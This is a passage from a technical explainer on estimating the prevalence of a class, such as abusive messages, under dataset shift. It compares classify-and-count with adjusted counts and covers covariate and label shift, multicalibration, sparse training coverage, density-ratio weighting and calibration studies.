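The theorem requires a score to work for every covered target, including very unlikely ones. If the staff expect only certain kinds of change, they can manage with less. Recall that the density ratio w(x) is how many times more common input x is in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift with full coverage:

PCC − target prevalence = E_T[s(X) − η(X)], **because the true posterior hasn't changed**

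= E_S[w(X) × (s(X) − η(X))], by the definition of the density ratio

PCC is therefore right if the score's errors on the source average to zero when weighted by the density ratio. In the two-group example, the density ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for group A and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for group B. The scores are 0.2 too high in A and 0.2 too low in B, so the error is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 × (−0.2) = 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12

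This is the 12-point gap between 30% and 42%. Since w depends only on the input, replacing η(X) with the actual label Y doesn't change the weighted average. The staff can therefore use last year's labels to test the condition for any density ratio they have in mind.

For the prevalence estimate to be unbiased on every target population in a family, the classifier's errors must average to zero when weighted by each target's density ratio. The table lists some families from the narrowest guarantee to the widest, though neither calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other.

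| Property on the source | Where errors average to zero | PCC is right if the shift changes only |
|---|---|---|
| No mean bias | Over the whole source | Nothing |
| Calibration | At each score | How common each score is |
| Multiaccuracy | In each chosen group | How common each group is |
| Multicalibration | At each score within each group | How common each combination of score and group is |
| Score equals the true posterior | At every input | The mix of inputs, in any way |

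Ordinary calibration does protect PCC from covariate shifts in which the density ratio depends only on the score. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives a slightly weaker condition for a single target, which is that the density ratio and the label are independent among source items with the same score. The two-group example doesn't meet this condition, because the messages that become more common are also more likely to be abusive.

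Multiaccuracy requires the average score to equal the average true posterior in every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that multiaccuracy needs less data and computation than multicalibration. For the two groups, multiaccuracy means average scores of 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B. PCC is then right for any mix of the two, even if the scores within each group are badly calibrated, as long as the mix of messages within each group stays the same.

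The staff could easily arrange this for a few groups by fitting Platt scaling with a separate shift B for each. At the best fit, the differences between scores and labels add up to zero within each group, for the same reason they do overall with a single shift (again ignoring softened labels). The staff would need enough positives in each group to estimate its shift, so 500 calibration messages would support a handful of groups at most.

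MCBoost is an iterative method for handling many groups or gradual changes. It fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the differences between the labels and the current scores. If the model finds a pattern, MCBoost adjusts the scores to reduce it and repeats the process until the remaining patterns are small enough.

### One set of scores for many targets

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, tested whether one set of scores built from source data alone could give good averages on many targets. The usual alternative, propensity weighting, trains a model to distinguish source items from target items, converts its output into density ratios, and weights the source labels by them. In the two-group example, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 50% = 42%. But the density ratios must be re-estimated for every new target.

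Kim and colleagues call scores universally adaptable if, on any target, their average is almost as accurate as the best propensity weighting from a given class of models. They proved that scores have this property if they satisfy

|E_S[c(X) × (Y − s(X))]| ≤ α

for every density ratio c that the class of models can express, where α is a small tolerance. The extra error is at most α plus a term that measures how far the best model's density ratio is from the true one. If the class contains the true density ratio, PCC is off by no more than α. Kim and colleagues call this condition multicalibration, but acknowledge that it is the weaker version usually known as multiaccuracy.

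Their main experiment estimated the share of people who died within 15 years of a health survey. The source was a US survey of 20,050 adults, with a far larger share of older people than the general population and a death rate of 27.7%. The target was another US survey of 19,738 people, with a weighted death rate of 17.6%. They trained a random forest on the source, using information such as age, income, smoking and health, then corrected its scores with MCBoost. They also treated each demographic group in the second survey as a separate target. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points for the whole population and some of these groups.

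| Target | True death rate | Source death rate | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Hispanic people | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Ages 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The uncorrected forest did reasonably well overall, but its estimate for people aged 18 to 24 was 8.3%, nearly four times the true rate. The correction reduced the error for all of the 12 groups except the oldest. It was also more accurate than weighting models fitted separately to each group in 7 of the 12, even though the corrected scores were built without any target data. The remaining errors can still be large in relative terms. The corrected estimate for the youngest group is off by 1.8 points, which is 79% of the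 true rate.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated the share of people who voted in the 2014 US midterm elections. They started with 31,319 online interviews and created artificial targets that differed from them by increasing amounts. They generated some shifts with logistic models and others with a decision tree. MCBoost with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, gave low errors overall. MCBoost with decision trees did well on the tree-based shift but poorly on the logistic ones. Propensity weighting was nearly unbiased even for extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely, especially under the logistic shifts.

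The protection therefore depends on whether the correction can represent the shift that occurs. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to individual predictions and measures of uncertainty. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends it to some forms of concept shift by using groups that depend on both the input and the label. PCC's guarantee still requires the true posterior to stay the same.

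### Choosing the groups

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, derived a more general bound in which the error on the target depends on how closely the correction's functions can approximate the density ratio. They also compared several versions of MCBoost on simulated data with four demographic groups. When neither the original model nor the correction was given the group variables, the correction barely reduced the bias within groups, even with flexible decision trees. Dividing the scores into finer ranges also made little difference.

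High accuracy didn't guarantee small biases either. Random forests were often more accurate overall than linear models but had larger biases within groups.

Kim and colleagues say multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since perfect predictions are always multicalibrated. However, Ye and Li found that with limited data, using more groups and score ranges improved calibration but could slightly increase overall prediction error, particularly when it divided the data into many small cells. They recommend using cross-validation to decide when to stop correcting.

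They also recommend choosing groups that reflect the expected shift, and suggest decision trees as a safer default when little is known about the shift. Trees worked best in their tests, which used complicated, nonlinear shifts. But in the voting experiment, trees did worse than ridge regression when the shift was logistic.

A system at Pinterest shows how the choice of groups matters. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of the content people view falls into categories such as AI-generated images. They sort classifier scores into ranges and estimate the prevalence in each range by having a language model label a sample from the whole platform. They then apply these estimates to about 100 experiments a day without labelling each one. This is PCC with a binning map, and it assumes that a given score corresponds to the same prevalence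 in every experiment.

That assumption held up well when Xu and colleagues compared countries, but they warn that it can fail between subject areas, because an image with a given score may be more likely to be AI-generated under Art than under Home Decor. This is the two-group problem. If Art became more or less popular, the estimate for the platform would be biased until the staff updated the calibration.

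In about 300 audits, the system's 95% intervals contained the estimate from fresh language-model labels 92% of the time. The fresh estimates are uncertain too, so even a perfectly calibrated system would score below 95%. However, the system and the fresh estimates rely on the same language model, so the audits can't detect errors in its labels.

The audits also included two filters that removed content with high scores. The system overestimated the effect of both, estimating reductions in prevalence of 27% and 36%, compared with 19% and 24% based on the fresh labels. These filters seem to change only the mix of scores, which calibration should handle. The differences may be partly chance, or the filters may also have changed which items appeared within each range of scores.

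Xu and colleagues propose testing whether the prevalence in each score range is the same across segments such as countries or subject areas. If the prevalence differs and there are enough labels, they suggest calibrating each segment separately. If labels are scarce, they suggest a compromise between the segment's own figures and the global ones.

The messaging platform's staff could do something similar before estimating this month's prevalence. They would list the features whose mix is likely to change, such as topic, forum, message length and the age of the sender's account, then use last year's check set to compare the average score with the share of abusive messages within each group. With 500 check messages in five equal groups, the standard error for each group would be about √(0.135 / 100), or 3.7 percentage points, so they could detect a gap of 20 points like the one in the example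 but not one of three or four.

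## Inputs that training barely covered

Even under covariate shift, PCC relies on the classifier's estimates of the true posterior, which tend to be worst for the kinds of message that were rare in its training data. If those kinds become common, PCC can be far off even though every message is as likely to be abusive as before.

### How a small error grows

The weighted formula for PCC's error shows how this happens:

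PCC − target prevalence = E_S[w(X) × (s(X) − η(X))]

This is the average error of the scores on the source, with each message weighted by its density ratio w(x).

Suppose 2% of last year's messages came from livestream chats, where viewers swear at the screen. The classifier gave these messages an average score of 0.9, but only half of them were abusive, so the scores were 0.4 too high on average. All its other scores were right. Across all of last year's messages, this error raised the average score by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

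This month, livestream chats make up 40% of all messages. Their density ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, so the error is now

0.02 × 20 × 0.4 = 0.16

and PCC is 16 points too high. The classifier and the true posteriors are the same as last year.

The staff would probably have missed this when they checked the scores. On 500 check messages, the average signed gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, twice the size of the bias. About 10 of those messages would be from livestreams, and their average gap has a standard error of √(0.25 / 10), or about 16 points. A gap of 40 points would stand out, but only if someone looked at livestreams separately.

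Tasche credits Amos Storkey with this objection to PCC. Storkey pointed out that most of the target's inputs may lie in a quite different region from most of the source's. The estimated posterior can then be badly biased for the inputs that are most common in the target. This can happen because the source has too few examples of some inputs, because the model extrapolates wrongly, or because the source has no examples of them. More labeled examples from the source help only with the first problem.

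### Too few examples to learn from

In a training set of 1,000 messages, about 20 would come from livestreams. Even a classifier that treated livestreams as a separate group would have to estimate the share of livestream messages that are abusive from 20 labels, with a standard error of √(0.25 / 20), or 11 points. Since livestreams are 40% of the target, this error alone gives PCC a standard error of 4.5 points.

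Most learning algorithms avoid relying on so few examples. A decision tree that requires at least 50 examples in each leaf has to group the livestream messages with others. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights will give a "livestream" feature a weight close to zero if a larger weight would improve the fit on the 20 messages by less than it would add to the penalty. Either way, livestream messages get about the same scores as similar messages elsewhere on the platform.

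With 10,000 labelled messages from last year, about 200 would be from livestreams, and the standard error for that group would fall to 3.5 points. The group would then add only 1.4 points to the standard error of PCC.

### A curve that continues the wrong way

Suppose the classifier's only input is the number of swear words in a message. Last year, 10% of messages with no swear words were abusive, along with 25% of those with one and 50% of those with two. Each extra swear word triples the odds of abuse, from 1:9 to 1:3 to 1:1, so a logistic curve fits all three points exactly. The source has no messages with more than two swear words, but the curve keeps tripling the odds, so it gives a message with four a score of 0.9. But people who swear that much are often joking with friends, and only 50% of messages with four swear words are abusive.

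A few examples of heavy swearing in the source data barely change the result. In the table, messages with four swear words make up 2% of the source and 40% of the target. The last column gives the logistic curve that best fits unlimited source data.

| Swear words | Share of source | Share of target | Truly abusive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 25% | 0.24 |
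| 2 | 18% | 11% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2% | 40% | 50% | 0.82 |
| Average over the source | | | 22.5% | 0.225 |
| Average over the target | | | 33% | 0.46 |

The score for four swear words falls only from 0.9 to 0.82, because bending the curve further would worsen the fit for the other 98% of messages. PCC estimates the prevalence at 46% when it is actually 33%. More source labels won't help, since this is already the best logistic curve for the source. The signed average error on the source won't reveal the problem either, because logistic regression makes the average score match the prevalence there.

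A more flexible model could learn that the curve levels off, but only with enough examples of heavy swearing. If the logistic form were correct for every number of swear words, thin coverage would matter much less. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the form of the model is correct, ordinary training on source data does as well on the target as any method can, up to a constant factor. But it is hard to know whether the form is correct, because the perfect fit at zero, one and two swear words is no evidence that the model will fit at four.

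*Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) describes the same problem in HIV trials. Some trials admitted only patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune health, was below a certain level. Even if such a trial showed exactly how a treatment's effect varies with CD4 count below that level, it would provide no information about the effect in patients above it.

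### No source examples at all

If the platform launched livestreams this year, last year's messages include none from livestreams. Tasche's results for covariate shift exclude this case by requiring the target to be absolutely continuous with respect to the source, meaning that any set of inputs with zero probability on the source also has zero probability on the target. Without this condition, the density ratio for livestreams would be 0.4 / 0, which is undefined.

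Assuming covariate shift alone isn't enough to determine the prevalence here. Half of the livestream messages could be abusive, or none of them, and the old labels and the new messages would be the same either way. A method that uses only these data must therefore give the same estimate in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

The data do still limit the possible answers. Let u be the share of the target that the source doesn't cover, A the prevalence among the covered target messages and B the prevalence among the uncovered ones. Then

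target prevalence = (1 − u) × A + u × B

The source labels can tell us A, because the covered messages have the same true posteriors as before. They tell us nothing about B, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

(1 − u) × A ≤ target prevalence ≤ (1 − u) × A + u

The width of this range is u, the uncovered share. In the swearing example, suppose the source had no messages with four swear words, so u is 40%. The covered messages contribute 13 points to the prevalence, so the true figure lies between 13% and 53%. If the uncovered messages score 0.9, PCC gives 49%. Of those 49 points, 36 come from extrapolation, which a reader can't tell from the estimate alone.

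These are known as worst-case bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces them to the economist Charles Manski and illustrates them with a survey of homeless people. Researchers want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of the people they interviewed. Assuming that the missing people resemble the others gives a single answer, but the data can't refute that assumption. A larger survey with the same share of missing people wouldn't narrow the bounds, because the researchers would have to find a larger share of the people they interviewed.

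Assumptions about the uncovered inputs can narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, face a similar problem when they estimate how well a new decision rule would work from records of an old rule that never took some of the actions. They split the average into a part the records cover and a part they don't. For the second part, they assume only that the outcome can't change too quickly between similar cases.

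In the swearing example, suppose each extra swear word changes the chance of abuse by at most 10 points beyond two swear words. The chance is 50% at two, so it must be between 30% and 70% at four. The range for the prevalence then narrows to

13 + 0.4 × 30 = 25% to 13 + 0.4 × 70 = 41%

Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. For example, a limit of 20 points per swear word gives a range of 17% to 49%. The data can't show which limit is right, and the limit also depends on how similarity is measured. Measuring similarity is simple for a count of swear words but much harder for whole messages.

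Another possible assumption is that more swearing never makes abuse less likely. The chance of abuse at four swear words is then at least 50%, so the prevalence is between 33% and 53%.

A kind of input may be missing from a finite sample by chance or by necessity, and the data are consistent with both. *Positivity* (2022) makes this point about empty cells in a table. A kind of message that makes up 0.2% of the source has a 14% chance of being absent from 1,000 training messages. Labelling more of last year's messages would fill that gap, but it wouldn't add livestream messages if there were no livestreams that year.

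A range can also be better than a single estimate when a region has only a few examples. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) reports a range in such cases to avoid relying on estimates from sparse regions, even though unlimited data would give a single answer. This makes the range wider than the labels strictly require.

### Confidence away from the training data

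In 2018, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network tends to give extreme probabilities to inputs unlike its training data, where one might hope for more cautious ones. These networks divide the space of inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in a single region. From there the log-odds change in a straight line, so the probability usually approaches 0 or 1. The logistic curve for swear words also approaches 1 as the count rises, and its score is above 0.999 at ten swear words.

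Real messages are rarely that extreme, so tests with realistic changes are more informative. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran a large comparison of methods under dataset shift and found that temperature scaling fitted on the original data often failed even under moderate shifts.

Newer models have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder using clean images from four collections, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, the average calibration error was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Almost every model became overconfident.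 Motion blur did much less damage.

Models' calibration on clean images barely predicted their calibration under cloud. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.07 at the middle severity. Encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs, although one might expect them to cope better with clouds. Lehmann and colleagues found that adding clouds changed the satellite encoders' internal representations less, which may explain why their confidence stayed high, but the evidence is only correlational.

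Standard remedies didn't help much. Neither temperature scaling on 400 clean images nor averaging five classifiers prevented the deterioration. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that averages over many possible functions, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

As in most studies of language models, these figures measure confidence in the chosen class, so they don't directly measure PCC's error. Heavy cloud also hides much of the scene, and a good classifier would then give each class a score close to its overall share. PCC's estimate would still be reasonable as long as the shares hadn't changed. If the classifier is instead highly confident in labels that are mostly wrong, the estimate can be poor even when the shares are the same.

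The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that language models are less well calibrated on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike their training data. Training for calibration helps only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, but gaps remained there.

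Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to overconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) found that the raw scores of CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images with descriptions, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. With two classes, the PCC estimate would then be close to 50% whatever the true prevalence. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for overconfidence before checking whether the probabilities are too extreme or too even.

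### Finding thin coverage

The staff can look for thin coverage without labelling any new messages. As in propensity weighting, they would train a second classifier to distinguish source messages from target messages. Let d(x) be its estimate of the probability that message x comes from the target, and let n_S and n_T be the numbers of source and target messages it trained on. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio is

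w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

With 1,000 messages from each period, 20 livestream messages would come from last year and 400 from this month. A well-calibrated second classifier would give livestream messages d = 400 / 420 = 0.952, and the formula gives the correct density ratio of 20. For all other messages, d is 600 / 1,580 = 0.38 and the ratio is 0.61.

If all the probabilities are close to 0.5, the second classifier cannot distinguish the two periods. The staff should read the target messages with probabilities close to 1, because last year's data contain few or no messages like them. They should score each message with a version of the classifier that didn't train on it, since a flexible model can memorise which messages came from which period.

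Large ratios are hard to estimate because a small error in d changes the ratio w by about (1 + w)² times as much, which is 441 times when w is 20. If d were 0.93 instead of 0.952, the ratio would be 13 instead of 20. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the method is sensitive to poor calibration of the second classifier and can give highly variable weights when the source and target overlap little.

One can test the estimated ratios by weighting the source messages by them and comparing the weighted averages of features with the target's averages. If the estimated ratio for livestreams were 13, their weighted share would be 0.02 × 13 = 26%, well below the actual 40%. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) adjusts the weights until such differences disappear for a chosen set of features. For PCC, the most important features are those related to errors in the scores.

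A large density ratio isn't always a problem. If every message included its date, the second classifier could separate the two periods perfectly, but the date would probably have no effect on whether a message is abusive. The staff should leave out such features but keep any that do affect whether a message is abusive, since dropping those could break the covariate shift assumption.

The effective sample size summarises how much information the source has about the target:

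effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In a calibration set of 1,000 messages, 20 have a weight of 20 and 980 have a weight of 0.612. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,370, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 8,370, or about 120. The 1,000 messages therefore estimate a target average about as precisely as 120 labelled messages from the target would. With the running example's Brier score of 0.135, the standard error of the estimated bias rises from 1.2 to 3.4 points.

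An empty region doesn't lower the effective sample size. If last year's data had no livestream messages, each of the 1,000 calibration messages would have a ratio of 0.6, and the effective sample size would still be the full 1,000. The average ratio on the source shows the gap, because it should be 1 when coverage is complete and here it is 0.6. The missing 0.4 is the uncovered share of the target, which is also the width of the worst-case bounds. Many programs rescale weights to average 1, so the staff should check the average before rescaling.

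Users of a language model usually don't have its original training data, so they can't compare the target with it. They can instead compare the target with the labelled messages they used to fit the calibration map.

### Training with weights

Density ratios can also correct for sparse training coverage. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) with importance weighting, which multiplies each source item's loss by its density ratio during training. With this weighting, errors on livestream messages count 20 times as much.

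In the swearing example, weighting the logistic regression changes its scores for zero, one, two and four swear words from 0.12, 0.24, 0.44 and 0.82 to 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.53. The score for two swear words is now much lower than the true figure of 0.5, but the average score over the target is 33%, which is exactly right.

The average is right because of the same balance property as before, now with weights. At the best fit,

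w₁(p₁ − y₁) + w₂(p₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(pₙ − yₙ) = 0

where pᵢ is the score and yᵢ the label of source item i. Dividing this sum by n gives an estimate of PCC's error on the target. A weighted logistic regression without a penalty therefore sets the estimated error to zero, even when no logistic curve fits the true posterior. This doesn't make PCC exact in practice, because the weights are estimates and the labels are a finite sample.

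When the form of the model is correct, weighting has no such benefit and only adds noise, so *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* warns against weighting by default. Weighting is easier to justify when the form is wrong. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the density ratio is then the best weight as the sample grows. With a limited sample, a smaller weight may do better.

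A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power below 1 or to cap them. The table shows how this changes the estimated error of PCC in the livestream example, where the true error is 16 points. The estimate is the weighted average gap between scores and labels on the 1,000 calibration messages.

| Weights | Livestream weight | Livestream share of total weight | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
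|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 0.8 points | 1,000 |
| Square root | 4.5 | 10% | 4.2 points | 733 |
| Capped at 5 | 5 | 14% | 5.7 points | 565 |
| Full | 20 | 40% | 16 points | 120 |

Weaker weights make the estimate more stable but leave most of the error uncorrected. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power to raise the weights to depends on things nobody knows in advance, including how wrong the model's form is and how accurate the estimated ratios are.

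Extreme weights can make estimates worse even when the reason for weighting is sound. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* estimated the mix of topics or product categories in small regions of networks, giving more weight to labelled items near each region. Giving unconnected items zero weight worked poorly on four of the five networks, because the estimates then depended on too few labels. A small minimum weight improved the estimates considerably.

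### Recalibrating with weights

One can also fit only the calibration map with weights, without retraining the classifier. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) does this for Platt scaling and temperature scaling. Weighted Platt scaling is the more natural choice for PCC because, unlike temperature scaling, it has the same balance property as weighted logistic regression.

Most of the research has used temperature scaling anyway, because its aim was reliable confidence in individual predictions. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) proposed CPCS in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The method estimates density ratios with a second classifier, then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted squared error on the source labels. They assume that the density ratio never exceeds some limit U, and their error bound includes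 a term that grows with (1 + U)⁴, so the guarantee weakens quickly as coverage gets thinner.

To keep the ratios small, CPCS also learns a new representation of the inputs in which source and target are hard to tell apart. But if that representation drops whatever distinguishes livestream chats from other messages, the ratios will be small even though livestream messages share scores with messages that are more likely to be abusive. Tasche warns that such representations can destroy the covariate shift property, for the same reason that equal scores can hide different groups.

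Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, noticed that adapting image classifiers to a new target made them more accurate but less well calibrated. Their method, TransCal, chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted expected calibration error. It also includes steps to limit bias from badly estimated weights and to reduce variance.

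Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a covariate shift leaves the share of positives at each score unchanged if and only if the average true posterior at that score is the same on the source and the target. Their method, which doesn't use density ratios, trains an extra output to estimate the true posterior, then penalises the classifier for differences between the source and target averages at each score.

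In one test, a small neural network trained on two collections of handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers. The calibration error was 61.9% without calibration, 63.7% with TransCal, 21.5% with the new method and 1.0% with labels from the target. The new method still estimates the true posterior from source labels, so where the source has no similar images, that estimate is an extrapolation too.

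Weighting works much better when the source covers the target and the ratios are easy to estimate. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on predictions of a robot's movements, using regions that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Under the strongest shift, the unweighted regions contained it only 55% of the time. Learned weights raised coverage by 36 points, to about the intended level, although the effective sample size fell as the shift grew. This was a controlled experiment, and there is little comparable evidence for prevalence estimates. González and colleagues note that researchers had hardly studied covariate shift in quantification.

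Weighting can't correct for a region where the source has no labels, because there is nothing there to weight. If the source had no messages with four swear words, weighting would correctly adjust the mix of the other messages and find that 22% of them are abusive. Applying that figure to the whole target assumes that messages with four swear words are abusive at the same rate as the rest, while the logistic curve's 49% is based on the assumption that the odds keep tripling. The true prevalence is 33%, but last year's labels are equally consistent with all three figures. The staff would need to label some of this month's messages with four swear words to decide between them.

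## Choosing between a plain average and an adjusted count

In the running example, 60% of last year's messages scored 0.1, 30% scored 0.4 and 10% scored 0.9. Suppose this month the shares are about 48%, 35% and 17%, and nobody has labelled any of the new messages. If the change is a covariate shift that leaves the share of abusive messages at each score unchanged, the prevalence is 34%. If it is a label shift, the prevalence is 50%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 messages, with rounded counts.

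| Score | Messages | Abusive under covariate shift | Abusive under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 481 | 48 (10%) | 111 (23%) |
| 0.4 | 346 | 138 (40%) | 222 (64%) |
| 0.9 | 174 | 156 (90%) | 167 (96%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 342 (34%) | 500 (50%) |

Both readings are consistent with all of last year's labels and this month's scores. PCC gives the first and PACC gives the second. Choosing a method therefore means choosing whether to assume that the share of abusive messages at each score has stayed the same (PCC) or that the distribution of scores within each class has (PACC). Scoring more messages would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

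The true prevalence may also lie outside the range between the two estimates. If the platform's rules have changed, for example, the prevalence could be 10% or 80% with the same scores.

### What unlabelled messages can test

Label shift makes a prediction that unlabelled messages can contradict. The new histogram of scores must be a mixture of two histograms that the staff already know from last year, one for abusive messages and one for civil ones:

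share at score v = q × (share of abusive messages at v) + (1 − q) × (share of civil messages at v)

The same prevalence q has to fit the observed share at every score. This month q = 50% fits, because an equal mixture of the two classes' score distributions gives the observed 48%, 35% and 17%, as it did during the feud.

Suppose the shares had been 60%, 20% and 20% instead. PACC would give a plausible 43%, but label shift alone could not produce these shares. About 25% of civil messages and 44% of abusive ones score 0.4, so every mixture of the two has at least 25% of its messages at that score, more than the 20% observed. The closest mixture has about 33% there. With 1,000 new messages and 500 labelled ones, the mismatch is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

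In general, the staff would run the test by finding the q that fits best, measuring the remaining gap with a chi-squared statistic, and simulating label shift to see how large a gap arises by chance. The simulation should also resample the labelled messages, because the two class histograms are themselves estimates. A histogram with k bars allows k − 2 independent checks, because requiring the bars to add up to 100% removes one and fitting q removes another. Hard labels give only two bars, so they allow no checks, and the only warning sign is an estimate below 0% or above 100%.

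The staff can also check other features of the messages. If 60% of last year's abusive messages and 30% of the civil ones came from the gaming forum, a label shift to 50% abuse would make 45% of all messages come from that forum. If the forum's share is 70%, something besides the class proportions has changed.

Passing these tests doesn't establish label shift, because any histogram of scores is also consistent with covariate shift. Whatever share of messages falls at each of the three scores, the abusive fractions at those scores could still be 10%, 40% and 90%. Unlabelled data can therefore be evidence against label shift but never against covariate shift. Rejecting label shift doesn't establish covariate shift either, since both assumptions may be false. González and colleagues conclude that no general method reliably identifies the type of shift.

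### Calibrating first and extrapolating second

Wu and Resnick divide the work into two phases, which makes it clear where the assumption enters. In the calibration phase, researchers label a sample from a base dataset and estimate the share of positives at each score. Combining these shares with the score histogram of the whole base dataset gives the joint distribution, meaning how common each combination of score and label is. For last year's messages it is:

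| Score | Abusive | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1% |

The extrapolation phase combines the score histogram of a target dataset with one property of this table. PCC uses the rows, which give the share of abusive messages at each score. Adjusted counts and other label-shift methods use the columns, which give the distribution of scores within each class.

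Using the joint distribution also prevents a mistake when the labelled sample isn't random. The staff might label 100 messages at each score to get more of the rare high-scoring ones. They would find about 10, 40 and 90 abusive messages, so the share at each score would be right. But 90 of the 140 abusive messages in the sample (64%) would score 0.9, compared with 33% in the whole collection. Wu and Resnick therefore calculate the class histograms from the joint distribution, not directly from the sample.

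They tested both assumptions in four simulations, each with 20,000 base items and 20,000 target items. They labelled up to 2,000 base items, taking at most 200 from each tenth of the score range, and fitted Platt scaling to them. In two simulations, only the class proportions changed. In the other two, the mix of scores changed, but the share of positives at each score stayed the same. The mixture model in the table is a distribution-matching method, so it assumes label shift.

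| What changed | Classifier | True prevalence, base to target | Mixture model | Calibrated PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class proportions | Strong | 20.0% to 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class proportions | Weak | 20.0% to 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Mix of scores | Strong | 23.1% to 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Mix of scores | Weak | 31.2% to 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the right assumption, every estimate was within two points of the truth, even with the weak classifier. With the wrong one, the strong classifier's estimates were off by 7 and 3 points, and the weak classifier's by 36 and 65. In the last row, the prevalence rose by only two points, but the mixture model's estimate was 98%.

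### Why a stronger classifier makes a wrong assumption cheaper

The formulas for label shift explain this pattern. Let p be the source prevalence, and let a and b be the average scores of positives and negatives. If the scores are calibrated on the source, then

PACC − PCC = (PCC − p) × [1 / (a − b) − 1]

In the running example, the average score rises by 7.25 points and a − b is 0.315. The two estimates therefore differ by 7.25 × 2.17, or about 16 points. With the same rise, they would differ by 0.8 points if a − b were 0.9 and by 65 points if it were 0.1.

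With a perfect classifier, a − b is 1, so the two methods give the same prevalence estimate. With a weak one, a small change in the average score shifts the PCC estimate by the same small amount and the PACC estimate by much more.

PCC's estimate always lies between the lowest and highest calibrated scores. If a weak classifier's calibrated probabilities run from 20% to 60%, PCC will estimate a prevalence of at least 20% even for a collection with no positives. Methods that assume label shift magnify changes instead, so their wrong estimates tend to be 0% or 100%.

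### A year of toxic comments

In their study of toxic comments, Wu and Resnick computed both estimates for each week of 2022, using labels from August 2021. Crowdworkers had labelled about 1,150 comments from each platform, and each label was the majority judgment of five people.

Perspective's raw scores were too high on all three platforms, so averaging them without calibration greatly overestimated prevalence. The calibration curves also differed between platforms. For example, a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. Using one curve for all three would have biased any comparison between them.

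The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. The intervals around each weekly estimate were fairly narrow, but the two methods often disagreed by much more than the intervals' width. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was below Reddit in the label-shift estimates but above it in the calibrated PCC estimates. A reader who saw only one set of estimates and its intervals could not tell that the ranking depended on an assumption.

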